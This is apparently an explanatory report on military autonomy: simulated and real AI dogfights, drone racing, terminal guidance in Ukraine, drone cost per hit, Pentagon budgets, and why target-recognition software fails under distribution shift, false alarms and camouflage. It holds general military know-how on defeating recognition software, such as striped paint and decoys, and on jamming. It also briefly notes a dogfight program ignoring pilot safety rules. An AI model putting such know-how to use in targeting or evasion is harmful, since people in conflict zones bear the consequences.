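Missile defence can also be too big to count as a structured task. In the 1980s the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the US on a planned defence against a mass attack with nuclear missiles. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* recounts his argument that the software would have to tell missiles from decoys, although nobody would know what either looked like before the battle. He also argued that nobody could test the software realistically or repair it during a war of 30 to 90 minutes. A gun that protects one ship avoids most of these problems, because crews can fire it at practice targets and engineers can fix what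 goes wrong.

Suppose a drone's camera shows a man digging beside a road. He may be burying a bomb, clearing a drain or digging a grave. Fitts would have a machine do the watching, if only because it does not tire, but would leave the decision to a person, because it takes judgment and reasoning from incomplete evidence. Cummings would place the decision near the top of her ladder, since no rule links using a shovel to being a combatant. In 2017 she thought a drone could hit a fixed target on a military base with a high probability of success, but she did not think it could tell from live pictures that it had found a particular person and would kill nobody else.

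Goldfarb and Lindsay distinguish two problems in targeting people. The data are poor because a camera records movements, not intentions. The judgment is hard because someone has to decide how certain they must be before killing a person. Better cameras would improve the data only slightly and wouldn't make the judgment any easier.

Whether a task is structured depends partly on how much its designers are willing to ignore. A commander could avoid making that judgment by writing a crude rule, such as treating anyone who digs near that road at night as an enemy. Software might follow the rule quite accurately, and the task would then look structured. But it would have moved into the upper right cell of the table, where a machine pursues a clear goal with bad information, and some of the people the machine killed would be farmers.

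All three accounts explain automation after the fact better than they predict it. If software does well at some task, anyone can say the task must have been structured all along. The accounts are useful only if people apply them before the result is known, as Cummings did with her two targets.

### Thirty-seven seconds

The case for automatic missile defence rests mostly on arithmetic. A missile that flies low over the sea stays below the horizon of a ship's radar until it is quite close. If the radar detects it 25 kilometres away and it flies at 680 metres per second, about twice the speed of sound, the time until impact is:

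25,000 m ÷ 680 m/s ≈ 37 seconds

The crew has only part of that time to decide, because the radar must first confirm that the object is real and work out its course, and the defence has to hit it some distance from the ship. The missile covers the last two kilometres in less than three seconds.

A well-trained crew might still manage to approve one shot. But if four missiles arrive together and an officer takes ten seconds to consider each, the officer needs 40 seconds and has 37. Software can assess all four at once. The case for removing people is weaker against slower missiles, because a missile flying at 300 metres per second takes 83 seconds to cover the same distance.

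This advantage in speed does not mean that the machine identifies its targets correctly, as the mistakes of Aegis and Patriot show. When it misidentifies a target, its speed leaves people less time to notice the error.

### Dogfights in simulation and in the air

In 2020, DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, tested software against a human pilot in the AlphaDogfight Trials. Eight teams entered programs that flew a simulated F-16 fighter in one-against-one combat at close range. The winning program, by the company Heron Systems, beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0.

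The runner-up, from Lockheed Martin, also won 5–0 against a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021) explain how it worked in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*. It learned by reinforcement learning, trying out actions in simulation and receiving a numerical reward when they worked. The team trained three separate programs, each for a particular kind of situation, then trained a fourth to choose which of the three should fly the aircraft at any given moment.

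In the simulation, an aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a narrow cone in front of its nose, with no modeling of shells in flight. With a 2-degree cone, that zone is about 105 feet wide at its far end, roughly twice the length of an F-16. Damage per second was (3,000 − d) ÷ 2,500, where d is the distance in feet, so it rose from zero at 3,000 feet to one at 500 feet.

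A beginner rarely gets an opponent into such a small zone, so a program rewarded only for damage might never learn anything. Pope and colleagues therefore added smaller rewards, based on expert knowledge of air combat, for steps that lead to a good position. The goal became clear partly because people had specified it in such detail.

The simulation also gave the software information that no pilot has: its opponent's exact position, speed, orientation and remaining "health", with no sensor errors. The software could not lose sight of an aircraft behind it, and it could adjust the controls 50 times a second. It did not have to follow the safety rules that pilots practise under, and Heron's program made head-on gun attacks, which those rules forbid because of the risk of collision.

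The human pilot was also handicapped, because he flew with a virtual-reality headset and could not feel the aircraft turn. The machine's five straight wins are still fairly strong evidence that it was better at this task, since one of two equal opponents would win all five fights only once in 32 matches. But the task was a close-range gun fight with perfect information, while modern fighters mostly aim to destroy each other with missiles from much further away. Pope and colleagues describe the dogfight as a starting point for building trust, because pilots have to master its basic manoeuvres before harder missions.

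DARPA and the US Air Force then moved the research to a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16. They made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 and changed more than 100,000 lines of software. In September 2023 the X-62A flew dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A did not have to take over during the dogfights.

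The Air Force did not publish a score. Frank Kendall, then its secretary, flew in the X-62A in May 2024 and later described the contest between the software and an experienced pilot as roughly even. If he was right, the software's clear superiority in simulated fights did not carry over to real ones. The flights do show that such software can control a real fighter close to another aircraft, which the simulation could not establish.

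### Drone racing

Drone racing is a fairer contest because the machine must use its own sensors. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Nature, 2023), Elia Kaufmann and colleagues tested a system called Swift against three human champions. Swift and the pilots raced small quadcopters of the same design through seven gates on a 75-metre lap.

Swift's software first combined camera pictures with readings from motion sensors to estimate where the drone was. A small neural network then turned the estimate into commands for the motors. The network trained in simulation for 100 million steps, which took about 50 minutes on one computer. The researchers recorded real flights and used them to correct the simulation where it differed from reality.

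Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions, beating Alex Vanover 5–4, Thomas Bitmatta 4–3 and Marvin Schaepper 6–3. It also had the fastest race time, about half a second ahead of the best human time. The number of wins is weak evidence that Swift was better, since a racer evenly matched with its opponents would win at least 15 of 25 races about a fifth of the time. The fastest time is better evidence that Swift could fly the course faster than the champions. Most of its defeats followed collisions with a gate or the other drone.

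Swift and the human pilots each had advantages. Swift reacted in about 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for an expert pilot, and its motion sensors gave it information that the pilots could not get from their video. But the pilots' video had a faster refresh rate than Swift's camera, and they had a week to practise on the track. They could also continue after a crash if the drone still worked, which Swift had not been trained to do, and changes in lighting affected them much less.

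Swift's researchers had chosen the course and the hardware themselves. In April 2025, at a competition in Abu Dhabi, a team from Delft University of Technology beat human pilots on a course it had not built. Its drone used a single forward-facing camera, flew at up to about 96 kilometres per hour and beat three former world champions of the Drone Champions League in a knockout tournament. This result makes it harder to attribute Swift's success to favourable test conditions. Unlike many military targets, however, race gates are in known places and nobody tries to hide them.

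### The last few hundred metres

The best-known combat figure comes from CSIS, which found that guidance software raised the success rate of drone attacks from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. CSIS says this makes attacks three to four times more likely to succeed, which is cautious because its figures imply a ratio between 3.5 and 8.

The figures come from interviews, and CSIS writes that several people from different Ukrainian military organizations and companies agreed on them. That is stronger evidence than one manufacturer's claim, but weaker than a trial in which pilots and software attack similar targets in similar conditions. Some of those interviewed also had guidance software to sell. The comparison also depends on which attempts they counted. A drone that jamming brings down on the way to its target is a failure for its pilot, but it may not count against guidance software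 that never took control.

The gain also depends on the pilot's skill. Operators told CSIS that most missions with small, cheap FPV drones succeed only 10 to 15 percent of the time, while very skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 percent. Software that succeeds 70 to 80 percent of the time is 1.4 to 2.7 times as successful as those skilled pilots. Its main effect may be to make an average pilot better than an excellent one without it, which is valuable to an army short of trained people.

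Much of the difference probably comes from the radio link, not the pilot's skill. The pilot's picture can arrive two or three seconds late, and a truck moving at 80 kilometres per hour travels 44 to 67 metres in that time. Jamming may also cut off the picture just before impact. Software on the drone has neither problem. It would be fairer to compare the software with a pilot who controls the drone through a fibre-optic cable.

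According to CSIS, Ukrainian forces expect these drones to hit within a "reasonable radius". A drone will probably hit the tank or trench, but it may miss the tank's most vulnerable part and damage the tank without destroying it. The hit rate therefore overstates how many targets the drones destroy, though a higher hit rate still means an army needs fewer drones for each hit. Some systems let the pilot make small corrections on the final approach if the link still works.

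### Recognizing targets in pictures

Software's record is more mixed when it has to recognize the target. The clearest early comparison, in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2015) by Olga Russakovsky and colleagues, used ordinary photographs. After practising on 500 pictures, a person took the same test as the software, labelling 1,500 pictures with up to five guesses for each from a list of 1,000 categories. His guesses missed the correct label for 5.1 percent of the pictures, compared with 6.8 percent for the best software of 2014.

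A second person, who had practised on only 100 pictures, missed 12 percent of a smaller set, so the software did worse than one person and better than the other. By the end of 2015 the best programs had an error rate below 4 percent. Cummings's examples of weak image recognition, such as 60 to 70 percent accuracy across 1,000 categories, came from studies published in 2012 and 2014 and were out of date when her paper appeared.

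Objects are harder to identify in pictures of a battlefield, where people hide things on purpose, than in everyday photographs. In *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024), Katrina Manson of Bloomberg reported figures for Maven, the Pentagon's system for finding objects in satellite and drone pictures. Soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven, which fell below 30 percent in snow. Machines had beaten people at identifying objects in everyday photographs, but Maven was still worse than these soldiers at identifying tanks. Newer software may well do better.

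A detection rate doesn't count false alarms, which can matter more. Suppose an area contains 100 tanks and 9,900 other vehicles. Software that finds 60 percent of the tanks and mistakes 1 percent of the other vehicles for tanks would report 60 real tanks and 99 false ones, so most of its reports would be wrong. A person who checked every report could remove many of these errors, but software that attacked by itself would act on them.

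Software can search far more pictures than people can and does not get tired, advantages that comparisons of accuracy leave out. CSIS reports that Ukrainian software could recognize targets from about one kilometre away in combat, up from 300 metres, and from two kilometres in ideal conditions. CSIS also says AI can spot decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, but elsewhere it lists both among the things that confuse recognition software. It gives no measured comparison with human operators that would show which is better at spotting them.

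### What the wins have in common

In the contests that machines won, people had already decided what to aim for. The simulated F-16 had one opponent, the racing drones had a fixed series of gates, and the FPV pilot had marked the truck. The machine had to control its own movement, correct small errors many times a second and achieve a measurable result. These tasks are at the skill level of Cummings's ladder. Missile defence is one level higher, because the system also applies a rule about which objects to shoot at. Software's advantage is much less certain when it has to recognize the target itself.

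The choice of contests also favours machines. A contest needs a task that software can attempt and a score that both sides accept, so the tasks chosen tend to be structured. Nobody has held a contest in judging whether a man with a shovel is a combatant, because the organizers would have to know the right answer for each man, and in war it is often impossible to find out.

These comparisons often test people under poor conditions, such as with a delayed picture or an unfamiliar headset. Sometimes people do work in such conditions, as when an FPV drone is jammed, and then the comparison is fair for practical purposes. An army choosing equipment needs to know how the software compares with the pilots and radio links it actually has, and how both compare with a person and software working together.

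## Why do armed forces field narrow systems now instead of waiting?

Guidance software is worth buying if it does better than the pilots and radio links an army already has, and in Ukraine it often does. An army that waited for general AI would keep losing drones to jamming, and the new AI might not fit on a cheap drone once it arrived. Fear of what rivals are doing also pushes armed forces to field narrow systems now. Still, the United States has fielded them much more slowly than it planned.

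### Jamming

When jamming cuts a drone's link to its pilot, the drone usually crashes or misses. CSIS reports that Russian units use portable jammers to protect the few hundred metres around valuable equipment, and larger ones to cover much wider areas. Ukraine's own jammers often interfere with Ukrainian drones too. Hills and buildings can also block the signal.

With terminal guidance, a pilot can lock on to a truck from outside the jammed area, and the drone then finishes the attack without a link to the pilot. But the pilot still needs video from the drone for long enough to find the truck, so jamming over a wide area can stop the attack before the software takes over. Long-range drones have a harder problem because they must cross a belt of jamming about 60 kilometres wide along the Russian border. Some of them navigate by comparing camera images with stored satellite pictures.

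Armed forces can also respond to jamming without autonomy, by buying drones that people control through fibre-optic cables. Many units in Ukraine use these cables, which are immune to jamming and also work behind hills. According to Steckler, a cable drone won the first phase of the Pentagon's Drone Dominance program, a competition for contracts worth more than $1 billion. The winner, the Shrike 10 Fiber from the Ukrainian company SkyFall and its British partner Skycutter, scored 99.3 out of 100, more than ten points ahead of the runner-up. The score included ease of use and speed of production, so it doesn't prove that cables work better than guidance software in combat.

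### Too few soldiers and pilots

A cable drone still needs a trained pilot, and Ukraine is short of people. Ukrainian officers and manufacturers repeatedly told CSIS that their main aim was to replace soldiers in direct combat with machines, because Russia has many more soldiers. Ukraine had no written strategy for this, but the aim already guided what commanders bought.

One reason is training time. According to Steckler, Ukrainian soldiers say that an FPV pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective. CSIS found that people can learn to use drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day. These figures probably don't measure the same thing. Half an hour may be enough to learn to lock on to a truck, but someone still has to fly the drone to the area and find the truck. The software mainly replaces the hardest manual skill, hitting a moving vehicle. A pilot who attacks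 from the side must keep turning to stay lined up with the vehicle, and one who attacks head-on has very little time to correct a mistake.

So far, software has made drone pilots more effective without replacing them. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and kept recruiting. Steckler found that every unmanned system in the war still needed at least one pilot, and many needed a crew. Even if one person could eventually manage many drones, Steckler expects armed forces to need more engineers, maintainers and mission planners.

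### The cost of a hit

Cheap drones often miss, so a drone's price can be misleading. A better measure is the average cost per hit, which is the price of one drone divided by the share of drones that hit.

Suppose a $500 FPV drone hits its target 15 percent of the time, and adding The Fourth Law's guidance module, which costs $300 according to Steckler, raises the hit rate to 75 percent. The $500 price is an assumption, though Steckler says most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000. The assumed hit rates are the midpoints of ranges that CSIS gathered in interviews.

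Without the module: $500 ÷ 0.15 ≈ $3,300 per hit

With the module: ($500 + $300) ÷ 0.75 ≈ $1,070 per hit

The module makes each drone 60 percent more expensive, but it reduces the average number of drones used per hit from 6.7 to 1.3, so each hit costs about two-thirds less. CSIS heard roughly the same, that one or two drones could often do what had taken eight or nine.

The saving depends heavily on how good the pilot is. The table changes only the hit rate without the module.

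| Hit rate without the module | Cost per hit without it | Cost per hit with it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | $5,000 | $1,070 |
| 15 percent | $3,300 | $1,070 |
| 30 percent | $1,670 | $1,070 |
| 47 percent | about $1,070 | $1,070 |
| 50 percent | $1,000 | $1,070 |

Very skilled pilots hit 30 to 50 percent of the time, so a $300 module saves no money for the best of them. It saves the most for average and poor pilots. CSIS puts the module's price at $50 to $100. At $100, the cost per hit would be $800, so the module would save money even for a pilot who hits half the time without it.

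The calculation leaves out the work of fitting the module. ZIR System's kit, for example, can take several weeks to a month to fit to a new type of drone. It also leaves out the danger to the crew. Each failed attack gives the enemy another chance to find them, so needing fewer attempts reduces their risk as well as saving money.

### Why the software is small

Even if a general-purpose model could do a soldier's thinking, it would be hard to run on a $500 drone. A bigger computer adds weight and drains the battery faster. Video arrives at 30 or more frames per second, with millions of pixels in each frame, so software that examines every frame has at most about 33 milliseconds for each one. Steckler reports that the best object-detection models for small onboard computers perform roughly 30 percent worse than laboratory versions, though he doesn't say on what measure. Models that can reason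 about a scene are even less practical, because on a drone they take far longer to decide than combat allows.

A drone that takes instructions from a large model in a data centre depends on a radio link, which jamming cuts. Jamming therefore makes autonomy more valuable and also prevents small drones from using the most capable software.

Larger aircraft have more room for the sensors and computers that capable autonomy needs. Steckler thinks this hardware is close to ready for aircraft like the YFQ-44A, an unmanned jet that the US company Anduril designed to fly alongside fighters. He thinks the United States may end up with many cheap drones that people control and far fewer large autonomous ones.

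Small models also need less data, and engineers can retrain them quickly. The Avengers, a team in Ukraine's defence ministry that builds software to analyse drone footage, found that several small models, each trained for a particular kind of footage, were much more accurate than one large model. The team had already seen training data go out of date quickly. In 2022 it trained models on video from roadside cameras. The models worked while Russian vehicles were moving along Ukrainian highways, but they became much less useful when Russian forces left northern Ukraine, and the team had to start collecting drone footage.

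Narrow systems can be cheap. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones, costs about $500 per station. It only recognizes drones and missiles by their sound, which is all air defence crews need it to do. When a new type of drone appears, the developers need about a week to collect enough recordings, and then they update all the stations remotely.

Low prices and quick updates also make mistakes easier to correct. A navy has good reason to wait for better technology before buying a warship, because it may be stuck with the wrong one for decades. If an army buys the wrong guidance module, it will soon use up the drones that carry it. One Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that if a system went bad, his unit stopped using it.

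### Fear that the opponent will go first

Governments also worry about falling behind. *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* (Konaev, Chahal and colleagues, 2020) quotes Mark Esper, then the US defense secretary, as saying that the first nation to harness AI would have "a decisive advantage on the battlefield for many, many years".

The argument can be laid out as a choice facing two rival states, A and B: field autonomous systems now or wait. The numbers rank each state's outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

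| | B waits | B fields now |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A: 3, B: 3 | A: 1, B: 4 |
| **A fields now** | A: 4, B: 1 | A: 2, B: 2 |

State A does better by fielding whether state B waits (4 instead of 3) or fields (2 instead of 1). B faces the same choice, so both field and get 2, although both would have preferred that neither field, which would have given them 3 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both states end up worse off because they pay for weapons that give neither an advantage, and perhaps also because crises between them become harder to control.

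The argument depends on those rankings. If the systems are so unreliable that a state would rather have both sides wait than field them alone, the 3s and 4s in the table change places. Each state then does best by doing what its rival does, so both can wait if each trusts the other to wait.

The argument is also weaker if latecomers can catch up quickly. CSIS says that opponents can copy a drone's hardware within weeks, although encrypted software takes them longer. If catching up takes only a few months, letting a rival go first may do less harm than fielding a bad weapon. Steckler thinks catching up is harder, because a country can copy a drone faster than it can train soldiers to use it, reorganize their units and build factories. He warns that starting after a major war has begun could be too late.

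States that expect to deal with each other for years could also agree to wait, with each threatening to field its own systems if the other cheats. This works only if they can detect cheating, which would be difficult because the same drone can be autonomous or not depending on its software and how its crew uses it.

The choice between waiting and fielding systems now fits the United States and China better than it fits Ukraine. Russia already uses drones with guidance software, so Ukraine can no longer choose for both sides to wait. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, says in UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* that a country facing an existential threat will use "whatever means possible". But the same article reports that the Ukrainian defence ministry's rules still prohibit fully autonomous operation. A state can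 therefore feel forced to adopt terminal guidance and still decide that people should choose the targets.

### What governments plan to spend

The United States has the largest published plan. For the 2027 fiscal year, the Pentagon has asked Congress for $53.6 billion for drones and related work, mostly under a new office called the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which received $225.9 million the year before. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) puts the group's share at $54.6 billion and the total for drones and defences against them at $75 billion.

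The group's budget would nominally grow more than 200-fold, but part of this increase probably reflects a change in how the Pentagon organizes its budget. A Pentagon official said in Task & Purpose's *Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight* that the request brings all of the department's work on unmanned systems under coordinated oversight for the first time. The group would have up to five years to spend the money, or less than $11 billion a year if spread evenly over that period.

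Only a small part of the money is specifically for autonomy. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, breaks the request down as follows:

- $16.9 billion to buy unmanned systems
- $14.4 billion for defences against them
- $13.5 billion for logistics in contested areas
- $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy"
- $4.3 billion for institutional systems and personnel

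Collaborative autonomy makes up about 8 percent of the total. Some of the money for buying drones will presumably also pay for autonomous software, so the real share is probably higher.

In October 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the Pentagon wanted about $50 billion more through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the US Senate pass budget measures with a simple majority. He expected hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems that year and millions in later years. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the Pentagon was already counting on reconciliation for $350 billion of its $1.5 trillion budget request. Its drone plans therefore depend on more than one vote in Congress.

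The Army announced in December 2025 that $1 billion would buy about 340,000 small drones over two years. That is about $2,900 each, nearly six times the price assumed for a Ukrainian FPV drone.

Ukraine builds hundreds of thousands of drones a month and uses about 9,000 a day, according to Steckler. It has also begun approving guidance modules as separate products, so that its armed forces can buy them in larger numbers for many types of drone. China's published defence budget shows little about its spending on autonomy, but Chinese companies make more than 80 percent of the world's commercial drones, and US manufacturers depend on China for batteries and rare earth minerals. If China and the United States both decided to build millions of drones, China would start with much more of the necessary industry.

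### Why fielding is slower than the plans

The Pentagon has made a similar promise before. In 2023 it launched Replicator, an initiative to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that they were meant particularly for the Pacific. By the deadline in August 2025, Replicator had delivered only hundreds. Most were Switchblades, loitering munitions that had struggled in Ukraine and cost about $100,000 each. The Pentagon dissolved Replicator later that year and moved its work into the DAWG. Defense One (2026) cites criticism in Congress, inconsistent funding and the program's lack of a permanent home.

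Two officials who had worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was to blame. The Pentagon had given Replicator no budget of its own because it wanted to avoid creating new bureaucracy, so the money had to come from the armed services, which insisted on their existing ways of awarding contracts. A committee from the services chose the aircraft. One office managed the Switchblade aircraft and another managed its munition. The units that received the drones got no new guidance on how to fight with them.

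Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, developed adoption-capacity theory to explain why some armed forces adopt new technology faster than others. According to the theory, speed depends on money and on how much an organization must change to use the technology at scale. A unit that already flies a drone needs to change little to add a guidance module to it. A force with hundreds of thousands of drones needs new training, supply lines and career paths, and a way to keep the drones from colliding with friendly aircraft. The theory fits the quick spread of modules in Ukraine and the slow progress of Replicator. But Ukraine was also fighting for survival, so comparing the two cases can't show how much of the difference came from organization rather than the war.

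Steckler identifies eight barriers to the use of AI in the US armed forces and considers how they would change in a total war against an equally strong opponent.

| Barrier | Example | Would a major war lower it? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Small onboard computers limit the software | Partly, though the hardest problems might remain |
| Military culture | The Army kept pairing Apache helicopters with Shadow drones until 2025, although some units left the drones behind when they deployed | Yes, after some early resistance |
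| Bureaucracy | Two offices shared responsibility for Replicator's Switchblades | Yes |
| Politics | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring its Global Hawk surveillance drones | Yes, among the first |
| Industry | US companies need Chinese parts | Partly, because new supply chains take years to build |
| Testing | The Navy took six years after the first flight to clear the MQ-8C unmanned helicopter for operations | Partly, because commanders would still want a minimum of safety |
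| Integration into units | In 2024 a warship captain fighting the Houthis in Yemen delayed an AI software update because he was unsure about using it in combat | Only a little |
| Human oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan sometimes waited an hour for permission to fire | Perhaps, if the war were much larger and faster than any so far |

These examples show that the barriers exist, but not how much delay each one causes. Some of the delays are useful. For example, a captain who doesn't understand a new AI system has good reason not to install it in the middle of a fight.

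The Pentagon is now trying to change its organization as well as its budget. In July 2026 Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for unmanned systems (Williams 2026, *Under new management*). In September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is supposed to bring the people who buy drones closer to those who use them. The target date is 1 October 2027, and the Pentagon still needs legislation from Congress (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). But central control doesn't guarantee speed. Steckler points out that a single office has managed the F-35 fighter since 2001, and the aircraft still ran more than a decade late.

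The best recent example of fast fielding is LUCAS, the Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System, an American attack drone that SpektreWorks reverse-engineered from Iran's Shahed. The company, which may have as few as 15 employees, won a $30 million contract for the drone in the summer of 2025, and US forces were using it in the war with Iran less than a year later. It didn't take a total war to remove the barriers to fielding it quickly, perhaps because the design already existed and the contract was small. It is unclear whether SpektreWorks could produce LUCAS in very large numbers.

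It is also unclear how autonomous the drone was when it entered combat. Dünya's *Pentagon'dan otonom savaş hamlesi* reports that the Pentagon has chosen the software company Shield AI to add its autonomy software to LUCAS so the drone can do more by itself. The first version therefore probably had only limited autonomy. LUCAS is good evidence that the United States can field a cheap drone quickly, but much weaker evidence of how quickly it can field an autonomous one.

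## Why do these systems fail in conditions they were not built for?

Small recognition models that fit on a cheap drone learn from pictures of particular places, vehicles and seasons. If the drone then encounters snow, a new paint scheme or a burnt-out tank, its software may miss real targets or report false ones. Engineers call this mismatch between the training data and the conditions of use "distribution shift". Retraining can fix many of these failures, but only after someone has noticed them and collected new pictures.

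### What a recognition model learns

To build a model that recognizes tanks, people collect pictures and label the tanks in them. Training a single algorithm might take 10,000 labelled images, according to The Economist's *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book about Maven. Training then gradually adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels.

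A model learns to recognise tanks from example pictures, without being given a definition of a tank. It learns whatever features help separate the tanks from everything else in those pictures. These may include tracks and a gun barrel, but also the army's usual paint or the colour of the ground. If most of the tanks stand on yellow sand, the model may treat sand as evidence of a tank. This does little harm while new pictures resemble the old ones, but in a green field the model has less evidence and may miss the tank.

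Models also attach a confidence to each answer. In a common design, the model gives every category a score and converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. Suppose a model has only three categories, tank, truck and bus, and the camera shows a combine harvester. The model scores it 4 for tank, 1 for truck and 0 for bus. The standard formula raises the number e (about 2.72) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

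e⁴ ÷ (e⁴ + e¹ + e⁰) = 54.6 ÷ 58.3 ≈ 94 percent

When a model labels a harvester as a tank with 94 percent confidence, the score means only that the harvester resembles a tank more than a truck or a bus. Many detectors can also classify an object as background, but they learned what background looks like from the same training pictures. Engineers can check whether answers with 94 percent confidence are right 94 percent of the time, but the result holds only for pictures like the ones they tested.

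### Two failed tests

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a US Air Force intelligence official, said that an experimental target recognition program performed poorly when testers changed its data. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, published by Defense One, reports that the program first received data from a sensor searching for one surface-to-surface missile at a slanted angle, then from a different sensor searching for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said that with the second sensor's data the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although its confidence was 90 percent.

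The figures are rough, because Simpson didn't say how many images the test used. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so it is unclear which change lowered the score. Air Force Times later wrote that the program scored 25 percent "in real conditions", but the score came from a test, not combat.

The false confidence is more worrying than the low accuracy because it makes errors harder to filter out. As a safeguard, an air force might ignore any answer with less than 80 percent confidence, but that would probably have let through most of the errors in Simpson's test.

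Distribution shift can also make software miss things that are plainly there. DARPA once tested a robot meant to detect people approaching a squad. Marines walked around in front of it for six days to provide training data. On the seventh day, they tried to reach and touch the robot undetected, and all eight succeeded. According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a box, and one held a fir tree in front of him.

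The software had learned to recognize people walking, and these Marines weren't walking. The story comes from a 2023 book by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who cautioned that the test did not show what AI could do by then. Six days of one squad walking about is also very little training data. But a human guard would not have needed training on boxes to notice one with Marines giggling inside.

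### New places, bad weather and damaged tanks

The Pentagon's Maven system has the longest public record of such failures. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong when the military first used it in Somalia in 2017. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson says the software picked up everything and its labels flickered on and off, so analysts soon stopped using it.

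Maven later improved, but only for the places it had data on. According to *Point, click, destroy*, models that succeeded 70 percent of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30 percent of the time in the Philippines. In Afghanistan, people had walked across dusty yellow ground, while in the Philippines they walked in front of thick green jungle. The background presumably differed much more than the people did.

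The algorithms also struggled in Ukraine with snow and with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Software may fail to recognize a damaged tank that can still move, or it may keep reporting a wreck as a target, and an army that trusts it will waste drones on the wreck.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) measured how fog affects software that detects drones in camera images, increasing the fog in steps. From about the fourth step, a standard model made no correct detections with high confidence. A model trained for fog still made some with about 80 percent confidence at every step. The share of false detections rose for both models, but it was lower for the fog-trained one from the second step onwards.

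When either model did find a drone, it marked the position about as precisely in thick fog as in light fog. Unlike the Air Force program's confidence, the standard model's confidence fell along with its performance, so an operator would get at least some warning.

Image collections often leave out conditions that these systems meet in the field. Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, found that a collection of military drone images did not cover the range of conditions in real use. They created greyscale, thermal, night-vision and obscured versions of the images to test models on. Tests like this take little effort, but they cover only the difficulties that researchers thought of.

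### Rare targets and false alarms

Software can also disappoint in the field when the vehicles look exactly as they did in the test. Suppose a detector finds 95 percent of military vehicles and wrongly flags 1 percent of other objects. Testers try it on 10,000 objects, half of which are military vehicles:

- Correct alarms: 5,000 × 0.95 = 4,750
- False alarms: 5,000 × 0.01 = 50
- Share of alarms that are right: 4,750 ÷ 4,800 ≈ 99 percent

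An army then uses it over an area with 10,000 objects, of which only 50 are military vehicles:

- Correct alarms: 50 × 0.95 = 47.5
- False alarms: 9,950 × 0.01 = 99.5
- Share of alarms that are right: 47.5 ÷ 147 ≈ 32 percent

About two-thirds of the alarms are now false, even though the detector's error rates are the same. What changed is the base rate, the share of objects that are targets. If p is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then:

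share of alarms that are right = pd ÷ (pd + (1 − p)f)

The table keeps d at 95 percent and f at 1 percent.

| Targets among 10,000 objects | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 50 | 99 percent |
| 1,000 | 950 | 90 | 91 percent |
| 100 | 95 | 99 | 49 percent |
| 50 | 47.5 | 99.5 | 32 percent |
| 10 | 9.5 | 99.9 | 9 percent |

When targets are rare, finding more of them hardly makes a detector's alarms more reliable. With 50 targets, if a detector found every one but still flagged one in 100 other objects, only 33 percent of its alarms would be correct. For 90 percent to be correct, the original detector would have to flag only one in about 1,900 other objects.

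A seller could truthfully quote "99 percent" for this detector as either the share of its alarms that are right in the test or the share of all objects it classifies correctly in the field. The field figure is high because nearly all the objects are harmless and the detector usually raises no alarm for them. A detector that never raised an alarm would score 99.5 percent on that measure. A test score is therefore of little use unless the tester also reports what it measures, how common targets were, and what else was in the pictures.

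*Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven was still making ten false detections per square kilometre long after its first use in Ukraine, which would be 1,000 over 100 square kilometres. The rarity of real targets matters much less for terminal guidance, because a pilot has already chosen the vehicle.

### Disguises and decoys

An enemy can cause distribution shift on purpose. *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) describes Russian supply trucks that began to appear that year with black-and-white stripes and swirls. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy explained that models learn an army's usual paint and markings as part of what its vehicles look like. A model that has never seen a striped truck may therefore fail to recognize one.

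Nobody has published a measurement of how well the stripes work. An analyst quoted in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) thought their effectiveness would depend on the quality of the drone's sensors and software, and on whether it also had a thermal camera. The stripes are easy for people to see, and Brave1 says a person authorizes every Ukrainian drone strike, so a pilot could still attack a striped truck that the software missed.

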